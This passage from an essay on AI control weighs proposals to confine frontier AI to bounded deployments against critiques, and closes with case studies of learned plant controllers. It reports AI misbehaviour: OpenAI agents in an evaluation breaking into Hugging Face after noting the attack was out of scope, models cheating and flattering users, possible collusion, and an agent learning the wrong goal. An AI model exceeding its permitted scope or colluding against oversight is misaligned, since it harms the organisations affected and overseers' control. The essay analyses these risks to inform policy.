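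This argument comes from game theory, and Bengio and colleagues report no experiment in which narrow systems colluded. Collusion seems to require a channel between the systems and enough general knowledge for each to recognise the other as useful. A model that knows only about pumps probably lacks that knowledge. Collusion is a greater concern when systems are narrow only because their permissions are limited, since the pump controller and the billing system may be copies of the same general model. Bengio and colleagues single out copies of one system as likely to collude because they may share goals.

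They call narrow deployment an obvious approach, but they mainly argue for AI that is general, has no goals and can take very few actions. Such a system would also need protection, because a user could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next and having ordinary software carry out the answers.

### Limiting the combination

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes the third kind of rule. Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, but the essay gives his own views. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, at levels matching or exceeding the best humans.

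As part of his case, Aguirre asks readers to imagine a chief executive whose staff all work a hundred times faster than the executive does. Industry guidance gives a plant operator at least twenty minutes to respond to a safety alarm, and in that time each of those staff would do 33 hours of work. Aguirre also cites Ashby's law, which in his rough statement requires a control system to have as many knobs and dials as the thing it controls has degrees of freedom. Bounded deployment answers this objection by reducing what people have to control. A model that can only pick one of six pump settings has few degrees of freedom, however capable it is.

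His rules are stricter for systems that are strong in more of the three properties. A system that is weak in all of them has no requirements to meet. If a system is strong in two, its developer must register with a national authority. Before deployment, the developer also needs independent audits and an approved safety case, which is a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. A system strong in all three needs approval before training. To deploy it, the developer must guarantee a limit on the risk of major harm and fit an off-switch that nobody can remove.

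Aguirre's tiers don't ban the combination outright, but they require a guarantee, which he defines as a probability for an event plus a reason to believe that number. Nobody can currently supply that for a general agent, so for now the requirement would work as a ban. Bengio and colleagues also point out that such guarantees are missing, and compare AI with aviation, which keeps the probability of catastrophic failure below one in a billion flight hours.

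The outright ban is on computing power above set caps. Until countries agree to lift them, nobody could use more than 10²⁷ operations to train a model or run one faster than 10²⁰ operations a second. At that speed, a machine would perform 10²⁷ operations in about 116 days. Aguirre concedes that the caps will have to change, citing a finding that the computing needed for the same performance in image recognition falls by a factor of 2.5 each year. If that held for frontier models, after three years a developer within the cap could match a model that would once have needed nearly 16 times as much computing.

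Aguirre would also make developers of systems strong in all three properties liable for harm without proof of fault, and make executives personally liable for gross negligence. Developers could escape the stricter liability by showing that a system is weak, narrow, passive or demonstrably controllable, or that it uses little computing. He defines a narrow system as one that its developers designed *and trained* for a limited set of tasks, and a passive one as largely unable to act alone even after modest modification. A frontier model confined to six pump settings is not narrow by this definition, because its training was general, and it is not passive, because its owner can easily give it more permissions. It would have to qualify as demonstrably controllable because of the gate around it.

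Aguirre acknowledges that pushing one of the properties very hard tends to raise the others, and that it may be difficult to build a general, highly capable model that nobody can easily turn into an agent. He points out that driving reliably takes extensive knowledge of the world, even though it looks like a narrow task. He would put an expert virology model in a stricter tier because it could be dangerous despite being narrow and passive.

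His institute, the Future of Life Institute, has continued to advocate both halves of the proposal. Its *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, published in October 2025, calls for prohibiting superintelligence and supports controllable tools in fields such as health and energy. In the institute's *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, published in May 2026, Aguirre argued for purpose-built tools with liability, access limits and external guardrails. In June 2026, responding to a warning from Anthropic about AI that improves itself, he said in the institute's *Anthropic warns of AI self-improvement risks* that AI companies were coming to recognise the need for a pause or slowdown in certain kinds of development.

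A much broader group has also taken up Aguirre's three properties. In May 2026, researchers, government institutes and AI companies met in Singapore to agree on priorities for safety research. The resulting consensus, with over 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes a method for limiting each property. Sandboxing limits autonomy by restricting what an agent can reach, and unlearning limits generality by suppressing knowledge of a dangerous field. To limit intelligence, the group recommends using models no more capable than the job requires, since people often ask frontier models for simple facts or summaries.

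The group's examples show why one weak property may be enough to keep an AI under control. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is highly intelligent in one field but neither general nor autonomous. A robotic lawnmower is autonomous but has little intelligence or generality. A future car that drove better than any human would be both autonomous and intelligent, but the group thinks it would pose a negligible risk of escaping control because it could only drive. Low generality would not remove ordinary dangers, such as the car running people over.

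The consensus is a research agenda and forbids nothing. Its contributors, who include staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, acknowledge that methods for avoiding hazardous capabilities are not always reliable or commercially competitive. Their agreement shows that limiting one property is a respectable engineering aim, but not that they would support making it compulsory.

### Who controls the next step

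Aguirre's rules classify a model partly by what someone could turn it into. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) classifies the whole system by how much of the system's program the model controls, so the same language model can appear at any of the paper's five levels.

| Level | What the model decides | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
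| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Everything the program does |
| Router | Which of several written paths to follow | How each path works |
| Tool call | Which function to run, and with what inputs | Which functions are available |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions to run, when, and whether to continue | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Nothing, once it is running |

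Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face object only to the last level of autonomy, the fully autonomous agent. They define this as an agent that can write and run its own code beyond predefined constraints, and argue that this freedom could let it override human control. They would accept semi-autonomous systems, depending on the task and on how people are involved.

They reached this view by collecting descriptions of agents from research, product marketing and news reports, and sorting the claimed benefits and risks by the values affected, such as accuracy, privacy and safety. They did not measure accident rates at each level, but their explanation of why risk should rise is plausible. A model that calls tools may pick the wrong one because of a factual error, and a multi-step agent can build on that error in later actions. An outsider who hijacks an agent can also do more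 damage if the agent has access to more.

The dividing line is not clear-cut. Programmers often give a multi-step agent a function that runs any command on a computer, which allows nearly everything even though people have chosen which functions exist. Conversely, an agent that writes code inside a sealed sandbox belongs at the top level of the table, but it may not count as fully autonomous under the definition, because its constraints hold. The important factor for takeover is how much the available functions can do together.

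In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler proposed thinking of advanced AI as a collection of services that perform tasks. He objected that studies of superintelligence usually imagined a single rational agent pursuing a goal. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. A translation service, for example, stops when it has finished the document, whereas an open-ended agent goes on pursuing its goal.

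Drexler expects the whole collection of AI services to be general even if no single service is. In a 2018 EA Global talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, he said that "comprehensive" in "comprehensive AI services" plays the same role as "general" in AGI. Agents would be among the products of this technology rather than its centre. Drexler (2025) suggests in *AI Prospects* that even being a generalist becomes a specialised role.

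Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* is mainly an account of how AI could develop, and it does not propose a ban. It supports the case for restriction by suggesting that bounded systems could do most of the work people want from a general agent. It also raises a problem for that case, because a large enough set of bounded services might automate everything a company does.

### Acemoglu's argument from training

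Daron Acemoglu, who won a Nobel prize in economics in 2024, wants narrower AI for a different reason. In *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier*, an October 2026 article in The Korea Times, he blames the way models are trained and writes that he sees no compelling evidence that they will escape human control if companies train and monitor them better.

Companies use reinforcement learning to improve a model's scores for user approval, completed tasks and test results in fields such as coding, law and mathematics. Each round adjusts the same weights, the numbers that determine how the whole model behaves. Acemoglu suspects that each round fits the model too closely to one score and distorts its behaviour elsewhere, in ways nobody can foresee. This would explain why models cheat, flatter users and give wrong answers with confidence. He would prefer a model trained for legal work and used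 only for that, so that bad habits learned in that training couldn't cause problems elsewhere.

Acemoglu's main example is the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 by OpenAI agents. In their reasoning log, the agents acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." He thinks the agents were like a car with a powerful engine and faulty brakes. In his view, the most common interpretation of the incident treats them like a supercar with a mind of its own.

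The log fits his diagnosis but is weaker support for his remedy. The agents misbehaved in order to do well at a cybersecurity evaluation, which is a fairly narrow task. Very narrow systems pick up wrong goals too. Bengio and colleagues describe a game-playing agent that learned to collect a coin at the end of each level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end anyway. The mistake didn't matter because the agent had no skills outside the game, but that narrowness hadn't prevented it from learning the wrong goal.

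Acemoglu says it is impossible to know for sure whether overfitting is the cause. Researchers could test the idea by training separate specialists and one general model on the same tasks, then comparing how often they cheat. Acemoglu considers it more realistic to build specialised applications that use only some of a general model's abilities than to create separate models. If his theory is right, such applications would limit the damage without removing the distortion, because the general model's weights would still have been shaped by every round of training.

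### What each proposal would permit

| Proposal | Would allow | Would forbid | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | General AI without goals; narrow agents with few actions, ideally behind a guardrail | No specific ban; they urge developers to turn away from general agents | Whether narrow agents would collude, and whether a guardrail could stop an agent that hides its goals |
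| Singapore meeting | Systems with whichever property is riskiest cut back | Nothing | How to make the cuts last, and who should require them |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Semi-autonomous systems | Agents that write and run code beyond preset constraints | Whether a sandbox counts as a constraint |
| Aguirre | Systems strong in one or two properties, under graded rules | Anything above the computing caps; all three properties together without a safety guarantee | How to keep a capable general model from becoming an agent |
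| Drexler | Bounded services, with agents among the products | Nothing | Who could take over from thousands of services at once |
| Acemoglu | Models or applications for one field, with carefully chosen measures of success | No specific ban; he wants companies to abandon the race for AGI | Whether specialised training would reduce cheating |

Only Aguirre, and Mitchell and colleagues, draw lines that a regulator could try to enforce, and both lines allow more than bounded deployments. Aguirre would allow a passive general adviser with no fixed task. Mitchell and colleagues would accept some multi-step agents for which nobody has a manual baseline. Confining frontier AI to uses with a tested fallback would be stricter than either proposal.

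### From working takeover to a restriction

Railway signalling can stop a train automatically before it hits another one, but people don't conclude from this that all transport should run on rails. They accept cars because a driver who loses control usually harms only a few others. Similarly, the fact that people can take over control in bounded deployments of AI is a reason to prefer those deployments, but forbidding all others requires further premises.

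One argument for keeping frontier AI to bounded deployments is that failures elsewhere would be too large or too permanent to accept. Bengio and colleagues rely on the precautionary principle, which calls for caution when a possible harm is extremely severe and its likelihood unknown. They point to surveys in which many machine-learning researchers put the chance of a catastrophe from superintelligence above 10%. Those answers are a reason for concern, but they can't be used to set a safety limit because they are opinions about systems that didn't exist. Aguirre argues that waiting is less harmful than rushing, since people can still build AGI later if they learn to do it safely. He accepts that slower medical progress would be a real loss. His argument assumes that others will wait, which is doubtful given the competition between companies and countries.

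Someone who shares only Acemoglu's worry has grounds for a milder policy, which is to delay wider deployment of frontier AI until the problem is fixed, and perhaps to proceed cautiously afterwards.

Advocates also need to show that lesser precautions would not be enough for open-ended uses. Plenty of office work is easy to undo. If an agent edits documents in a folder that keeps every earlier version, staff can restore yesterday's copy without knowing the agent's operating envelope. But this safeguard fails if the agent can delete the old versions or send the documents to someone. This suggests that a rule based on whether people can reverse an action could allow many open-ended tasks that a strict bounded-deployment rule would exclude.

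The bounds also have to hold with a frontier model inside them. The theorem on gates holds however capable the controller is, provided that the controller has no other route to the equipment. With a model trained only on pump data, whether such a route exists depends mostly on the wiring. A model that can find unknown flaws in software may discover a route that the engineers missed. The guarantee therefore depends more on the model's abilities than it first appears, which is a good reason to prefer narrow training to restricting a frontier model's permissions where either would work.

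The bounds also have to hold when an organisation runs many deployments at once. Suppose a hospital has twenty bounded AI systems, each with a tested fallback that needs two trained people. If it has ten such people, it can run five of the jobs by hand, which is ample when systems break down separately. But if all twenty systems use the same frontier model and its maker withdraws it over a fault, the hospital needs forty people at once. The hospital could therefore be unable to take over all the jobs, even though each fallback works on its own and no system colludes with another.

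Finally, a rule about deployment would not address dangers that arise before deployment. According to the Singapore group, companies now use their most capable models internally first, including to develop new models and automate safety checks. Restrictions on customers' uses would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which began in an evaluation. Aguirre's computing caps would also apply inside the laboratory, and a company that trained only narrow models would have no general agent that could escape. Permissions would help only if the company imposed them on its own staff and experiments from the start.

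## The case against such a restriction

Critics of confining frontier AI to bounded deployments disagree about what is wrong with the idea. Some expect competition to break any such limit, because systems that are free to act will outperform systems that aren't. Others think the limit is unnecessary, because people have many other ways to control AI, and that it could do harm. These are good arguments against a rule that covers every frontier model, whoever runs it and for whatever purpose, but they are weaker against a rule that covers only uses where a failure would be severe and hard to undo.

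### Why competitors would choose agents

In the early 2010s Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps. The software calculates the best-scoring route and displays it. An agent would do the same calculation and then drive the car. Programmers can usually separate the two steps, so they could build a very capable "tool AI" and leave every action to people.

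The pseudonymous writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that this arrangement is unstable. Part of the argument is economic and rests on Amdahl's law, by which speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps come to take most of the time. If a human reviewer accounts for half the delay in a trading decision, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the speed.

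The handicap grows as AI improves. Suppose an AI drafts a contract in ten minutes and a lawyer checks it in another ten. A rival that skips the check is twice as fast. Once the AI needs only one minute, the rival is eleven times as fast.

A human reviewer may eventually make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with a computer's help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Gwern writes that by around 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, and that people now mostly prepare the computer's openings. Reviewers who rarely overrule a machine also lose the skill to do so, as Bainbridge warned about plant operators.

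The rest of Gwern's argument is about intelligence. A system that can choose what to learn from needs far less data. Suppose a chemist wants to find the temperature above which a product spoils, to within a thousandth of the possible range. Testing temperatures at random takes on the order of 1,000 tests. If the chemist instead tests the midpoint, discards the half that can't contain the answer and repeats, ten tests are enough, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. On simple problems like this one, choosing the examples reduces the number needed to reach an error of ε from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε).

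Similar choices help at every level of an AI system. A neural network can choose which parts of an input to concentrate on and how long to keep computing, and software can choose its training examples or its design. AlphaGo, the Go program, reached professional level by learning to predict human moves, but it became superhuman only by playing against itself, which took it into positions that the human games did not contain. Such choices matter even more for a robot arm learning to grip. A dataset of random arm movements would probably contain no successful grips, so a system that can't try out movements of its own has nothing to learn from.

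Gwern also offers a short proof that the best agent does at least as well as the best tool, and better wherever acting helps. An agent can decline to act, in which case it is a tool. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act, and enough time to make up for the losses from exploring. It also covers only how well the best systems perform, not how badly they can fail.

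Some people who want much stricter rules accept much of this argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban on superintelligence, discuss it in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that companies are trying to build agents because it makes business sense and users want them. They add that AIs tend to become more driven as companies train them to be more effective, whether or not the engineers would prefer a docile tool.

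### Agents with a short list of actions

Gwern criticizes AI that only advises, but a bounded deployment can contain an agent. For example, a learned controller can reset a distillation column's setpoints every minute without anyone's approval, while an automatic gate checks each action far faster than a human reviewer could. The objection from Amdahl's law, that slow human review limits the speed of the whole system, therefore doesn't apply to this arrangement.

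Financial trading, Gwern's own example, has moved in this direction. Algorithms trade without waiting for people. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recount in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, that the Flash Crash of 2010, in which high-frequency trading may have played a part, was followed by new curbs such as circuit breakers. A circuit breaker halts trading when prices fall too far, so it works like an interlock. Gwern also uses Knight Capital, a trading firm whose faulty software lost more than $400 million in under an hour in 2012, to show that profitable firms can't keep many people in the loop. The loss is an equally good reason to put fast automatic limits on trading software.

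A short list of options may also capture much of the benefit of choosing. Gwern cites a result that if each arriving job joins the shorter of two randomly picked queues, rather than a single randomly picked queue, the longest expected delay falls dramatically. Comparing three or more queues adds comparatively little. This undercuts the assumption that more freedom always brings much better performance, though a theorem about queues doesn't establish a law about AI.

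The restriction would rule out some of the most valuable uses of AI, including designing other AI. An AI that picks settings for training another model may have only six options, but nobody has measured the limits within which the resulting model is safe, so the task has no known operating envelope. A company that strictly obeyed the restriction would have to stop using AI to design AI, and would probably progress more slowly than a rival that carried on.

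Gwern's argument therefore defeats a rule that AI may only give advice, at least if competitors would have to keep it voluntarily. Against bounded deployments, it shows only that owners will always have a reason to loosen the bounds. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters or of many systems failing together could slow or even stop the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there". Drexler, whose view Gwern lists as an opposing one, expects narrow tools to win economically despite the advantages of agency.

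### Two pilots in the cockpit

Other industries have faced this pressure for decades. An airline would save money by flying with one pilot, but American and European rules require at least two on large airliners. Gwern doubts that human pilots make flights safer on balance, but they are still in the cockpit. A conventional nuclear power station would be cheaper without back-up cooling, but no serious regulator would license one. Companies still compete fiercely within these rules, but an aircraft that can't legally carry passengers gives an airline no advantage, however cheap it is.

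Strict rules do not necessarily weaken a country. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) criticises AI developers who compare the dangers of AI to those of the nuclear age but use talk of an arms race to discard that era's safety thresholds. According to the paper, those thresholds arguably made American military capabilities and critical infrastructure more resilient.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that countries raced to build nuclear weapons, but did not race to build nuclear power because people felt the effects of accidents locally and a powerful backlash followed in many countries. This supports the view that the public can keep a profitable technology within limits. But they also think the backlash severely limited nuclear power's potential, and a restriction on AI could similarly limit what AI achieves.

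The comparison is imperfect. Anyone can copy a model whose weights are public, which isn't possible with a reactor. Aviation regulators can also hold an aircraft to an estimated failure rate, but nobody can yet estimate one for a general agent.

Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, argues in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that the risks of frontier AI are too varied for one licensing body and that a licensing regime would concentrate too much power. He doesn't think leaving AI unregulated will work either. His objection is strong against a single licence for general models but weaker against rules for particular uses, because the regulator that inspects a chemical plant's interlocks could also inspect the gate around its learned controller.

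Military uses are the hardest to restrict, because civil safety rules generally don't bind armed forces. Gwern describes the US Air Force struggling to recruit enough pilots to oversee its drones, and the Pentagon gradually moving towards autonomous ones to stay ahead of Russia and China. In September 2026 President Trump told the United Nations that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) treats this remark as the race at its most blatant. The same month, according to NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026), the heads of two of the leading companies called for a slowdown, which is consistent with continuing to race if the limit would bind their rivals too.

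So a restriction on civilian uses could still work despite competition, but it would have to be law. Few governments would apply it to their own forces unless their rivals did the same.

### Defence against unrestricted agents

Some people will ignore even a well-enforced law. Suppose every hospital and bank in a country confines its AI to bounded deployments, while criminals and hostile states run general agents that look for software flaws day and night. The restriction would then have denied general agents only to the defenders.

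Anthropic's Mythos model illustrated this concern in the spring of 2026. Anthropic judged the model's hacking abilities too dangerous for general release but, as Ball describes, let firms including JPMorgan Chase, Apple and Microsoft join Project Glasswing, which patches the flaws that Mythos finds in important software. *After Mythos*, a policy paper from the think tank IAPS, calls for more automated defence. The argument also applies to biology. An article in Persuasion against banning superintelligence points out that AI able to design a deadly virus might also help develop a vaccine quickly, and asks whether people should give up the vaccine for fear of the virus.

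Much defensive cybersecurity work would fit within the restriction, however. A model can search for flaws in a copy of a program inside a sandbox and propose a patch. Engineers can test the patch and return to the old version if it fails. Live attacks leave less time. If an intruder reaches a new machine every 30 seconds and a person takes ten minutes to approve disconnecting one, the intruder reaches twenty more machines first. Automatic disconnection removes that delay, and it requires only a short list of actions, such as cutting off a machine or cancelling a password. A hospital using such a system would need a tested way of working without the machines it cuts off.

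Other defensive work doesn't fit such a restriction. Following a skilled intruder through unfamiliar systems means improvising, and an attacker who knows the defender's list of actions can plan around it. A defender limited to that list may not always keep up with an attacker who has no such limits.

This is the best argument against a full restriction, and I see no way for a national rule without exceptions to survive it.

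 An exemption for vetted defenders would answer much of it, and Project Glasswing already works roughly like one.

Exemptions create a different danger, because the exempt organisations would hold the most powerful agents. In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects governments to take control of frontier AI on security grounds, and warns that it could end up with intelligence agencies or capricious political appointees. He wants security measures that also distribute some of the power. Officials can also use such authority clumsily. According to Lawfare, the US government shut down public access to Mythos over a vulnerability that Anthropic claimed was common in openly available models.

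In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes a broader version of the problem, in which a country or company whose rivals use superintelligence may have to deploy its own or lose. If he is right, the same pressure would defeat any precaution that puts the side taking it at a disadvantage, including lengthy safety tests. His argument is therefore more a reason to seek agreement between rivals than an objection to bounded deployment in particular.

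### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such a restriction is needed. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades while people stayed in charge. They argue that people can keep control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

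Narayanan and Kapoor think discussions of control concentrate too much on two extremes: training a model to make safe decisions by itself, and having a person approve everything it does. They expect constant approval to turn into rubber-stamping or to lose out to a less safe competitor, which is close to Gwern's argument. But they see many options in between, including audits, monitoring, fail-safes, circuit breakers and least privilege, the security principle of giving a program access only to what its job requires.

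Several of these safeguards are also components of a bounded deployment. The disagreement is about whether every frontier model needs every component of one. For an agent that edits documents, least privilege and saved earlier versions may be enough. This is a strong argument against a full restriction, but a weaker one against restricting AI that controls a power grid.

Their other main argument is that adoption is slow where the stakes are high. They reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning that predict people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as predicting crime risk. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Newer methods can fail in ways that testing misses. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Its predictions were based partly on whether a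 doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

Slow adoption gives people time to notice such faults, but it is partly a result of regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor write that regulation often enforces the limits on how fast AI is adopted, and cite the American regulator of medical devices and the EU's AI Act. A hospital's caution under those rules is poor evidence that it would be as cautious without them. Slow adoption by customers also doesn't stop agents from causing trouble inside an AI company before release.

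### What Narayanan and Kapoor have revised

The incidents of 2026 exposed that gap, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged it that September in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. They wrote that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity.

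Having many forms of control is reassuring only if companies use them. Narayanan and Kapoor think that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, but that OpenAI didn't apply them. They also reject the view, common among security practitioners, that controlling agents is a solved problem. They say control will keep pace with more capable agents only if companies invest enough in it.

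They still do not support confinement. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do, along with more research on control, better tools and standards for how companies organise safety work. They also think events have supported their expectation of gradual change, because people discovered the agents' misbehaviour while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done. This is a fair account of 2026, but future agents may hide their misbehaviour better, and the early warnings could then stop.

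In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said the whole framework holds "unless and until" there is a sharp break with the past, for example because AI begins to improve itself. He takes that possibility seriously but isn't very worried about it. Many advocates of restriction are, so much of the dispute is about how likely such a break is. Evidence from past technologies can't settle that question, because none of them could design its own successor.

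### Resilience and the cost of drastic rules

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that drastic rules can leave society less safe. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), they named three signs of an extraordinary intervention: it restricts people before any harm has occurred, it burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and it bypasses the normal lawmaking process. A policy that shows more of these signs needs a stronger justification.

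Their main comparison is with nuclear non-proliferation, which took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. It was somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. They argue that AI has no comparable physical bottleneck and that adversaries can match frontier models within months. A government that tried to keep dangerous abilities scarce would need ever more intrusive rules. If somebody then found a much cheaper way to train models, those rules would suddenly stop working, and a society that had relied on them would be unprepared.

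Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. When worms began to spread across the internet, companies responded by paying people to report flaws, improving operating systems and patching faster. Software that finds flaws far faster than any person has been freely available for years, and defenders have made it one of their main tools. Governments could reduce the risk of biological attacks by improving the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which helps whether or not the attacker used AI. Narayanan and Kapoor accept, though, that limiting access to advanced models might help in the short run.

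Most of this concerns misuse, but the case for bounded deployment is largely about systems that fail or misbehave when ordinary owners use them. In those cases the restriction burdens the company whose system would do the damage, so the second sign is mostly absent. The rule would still be precautionary, and whether it bypassed the normal process would depend on whether a legislature passed it.

Requiring a tested fallback is itself a way to build resilience. A hospital that can run a ward without its AI can keep the ward open whether the AI has a bug, is attacked or is withdrawn by its supplier. Such a requirement fits well with the research organisation RAND's argument that a durable strategy depends less on how companies develop models than on how people deploy them and on the society around them.

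A restriction works against resilience when it keeps good tools from people who would use them to repair weaknesses. Narayanan and Kapoor mention schools, hospitals and power grids, many of which have poor defences. A full restriction would make it harder for a grid company to use a general agent to look for holes in its own security. A narrower rule could let the company run the agent on a copy of its systems but not connect it to the grid's switches.

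## How AI controllers have fared in working plants

A few companies already let learned controllers run equipment within limits, with interlocks and a fallback in place. Restricting frontier AI to such uses would be attractive only if the uses are both safe and useful, and these sites provide some evidence on both questions. The best-known site is a distillation column in Japan that a learned controller has run since 2022.

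### The butadiene column at Yokkaichi

In *"A world's first" is now routine*, the Japanese automation company Yokogawa describes an AI it supplied to ENEOS Materials, which makes synthetic rubber. ENEOS's Yokkaichi plant distils butadiene, a raw material for rubber, from a mixture of hydrocarbons with similar boiling points. At one column, operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible, since steam has to supply the rest. ENEOS staff had already tried to automate the valves with ordinary control loops and with a supervisory optimizer. Neither worked, partly because changes in the weather kept disturbing the column.

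ENEOS chose the column for that reason. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at the company, told a Yokogawa conference in 2026 that ENEOS did not want to replace conventional controllers where they already worked well. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a report that Yokogawa sponsored, sets out the steps Sakura described. Engineers built a simulator from the plant's data and used it to train the controller by reinforcement learning. They then checked the controller's behaviour against plant data and their own knowledge of the process. If its actions were hard to explain or the energy saving looked doubtful, they retrained it.

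For the next six months the controller only gave advice. Operators reviewed its proposed valve settings and typed the ones they accepted into the plant's control system. From 17 January to 21 February 2022 it moved the valves itself. Nobody took manual control during those 35 days (840 hours), and all of the column's product met specification. If operators had adjusted the valves every 15 minutes, they would have done so about 3,360 times.

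Some operators did want to take over. During the 35 days, several phoned an ENEOS employee to ask whether they could stop the AI, which was moving the valves in ways they had never thought of. So the absence of takeovers partly reflects a decision to leave the controller on. The calls are slightly worrying, because an operator who feels they must ask permission loses time. Staff say the operators are now comfortable with the AI.

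The field test resumed after a maintenance shutdown. In a joint announcement with ENEOS, Yokogawa (2023) reported that the controller coped with outside temperatures that varied by about 40°C over the year and used 40% less steam than manual control. According to a footnote, the reduction is relative to the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, not the whole plant's steam use. ENEOS adopted the controller permanently in 2023. By the 2026 conference it had run for over four years, and Sakura reported no problems related to the model.

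The safeguards around the controller are conventional. Fixed rules limit what it can do as it aims to keep the level within 5% of the target. The plant's existing alarms and interlocks stayed in service. Operators can stop the AI and return to conventional control, an arrangement similar to Simplex but with a person doing the switching. Sakura's main principle was that the AI should never be the only safety barrier.

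On this column, though, conventional control means operators adjusting two valves every 15 minutes, because earlier attempts at automation had failed. The fallback therefore depends on operators still being able to do this. They probably have enough time to take over in normal running, since they used to leave the valves alone for 15 minutes, but a fault could develop faster than that. Engineers trying out a new version of the AI can also go back to the previous one.

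All of these figures come from ENEOS and Yokogawa, and Yokogawa sells the technology. The long service is fairly convincing, because a chemical company has little reason to keep a controller that spoils its product. The steam saving is harder to judge, since it depends on how much steam the operators used before. The companies' accounts also differ on whether the same model ran the column throughout. The 2023 announcement says the same model stayed in use after engineers modified the plant during a shutdown, while the later customer story describes a new, more stable version starting up in April 2022. If the later story is right, engineers maintained and improved the system over the four years, as they do with most industrial equipment.

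### The Fadhili gas plant

Yokogawa has since installed the same kind of AI at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several coordinated AI agents now control a more complicated process, acid gas removal. This process washes natural gas with an amine solution that absorbs hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide, then uses steam to drive those gases out so the solution can be reused. The agents are controllers trained on a plant simulator, and have little in common with agents that browse the web or write code.

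Engineers introduced the AI agents in three phases, extending their control section by section. Yokogawa (2025) reported that the plant used 10–15% less amine and steam and about 5% less power, and that operators intervened manually far less often. The agents work through the plant's existing control system, and Engineer Live's *AI agency* reports that the safety and interlock functions remained intact.

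Yokogawa described these results as initial and was still evaluating the installation in October 2025. Its announcement does not give the length of the trial, the baseline for the savings or how many interventions remained. Fadhili therefore shows that a second large company was willing to try the approach, but it adds little to the evidence from ENEOS on how well the approach works over several years.

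### Google's data centres and what became of them

Google tried AI control of cooling earlier and published more about its safeguards. It began in 2016 with software that only made recommendations. In Sequoia Capital's *Phaidra's Jim Gao on Building the Fourth Industrial Revolution with Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, who helped develop the software, recalls a pilot at a couple of data centres. Experts reviewed the recommendations and carried them out by hand, and the energy saving reached about 40%. But the operators got tired of checking their email every 15 minutes for instructions and asked whether the AI could act directly. Gwern had predicted this kind of pressure to remove people from the loop.

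*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the system that Google built next. Every five minutes it took readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature. The system discarded actions in which it had low confidence and, from the rest, chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use that met the operators' safety constraints. The data centre's own control system then checked that action against a separate set of constraints before carrying it out.

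If the AI violated a constraint, the system automatically switched to a neutral state. Operators could also leave AI control at any time, and the site's ordinary rules would take over without a sudden jump in the settings. Over nine months, the improvement in cooling efficiency over the historical baseline rose from 12% to about 30%. Google gave up some of the savings for safety by confining the AI to a narrower range than it could have used, but planned to widen that range as the technology matured.

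It is unclear whether Google still uses the system. *Driving sustainable innovation for society*, Google's current page on data-centre sustainability, reports that in 2025 cooling and other overheads added an average of 9% to the electricity used by the computing equipment. The page credits efficient facilities, chips and models but does not mention AI control of cooling. This is weak evidence that Google dropped the system, because the page mentions few specific methods. At this level of efficiency, cutting the remaining cooling energy by 30% would save less than 3% of a data centre's electricity.

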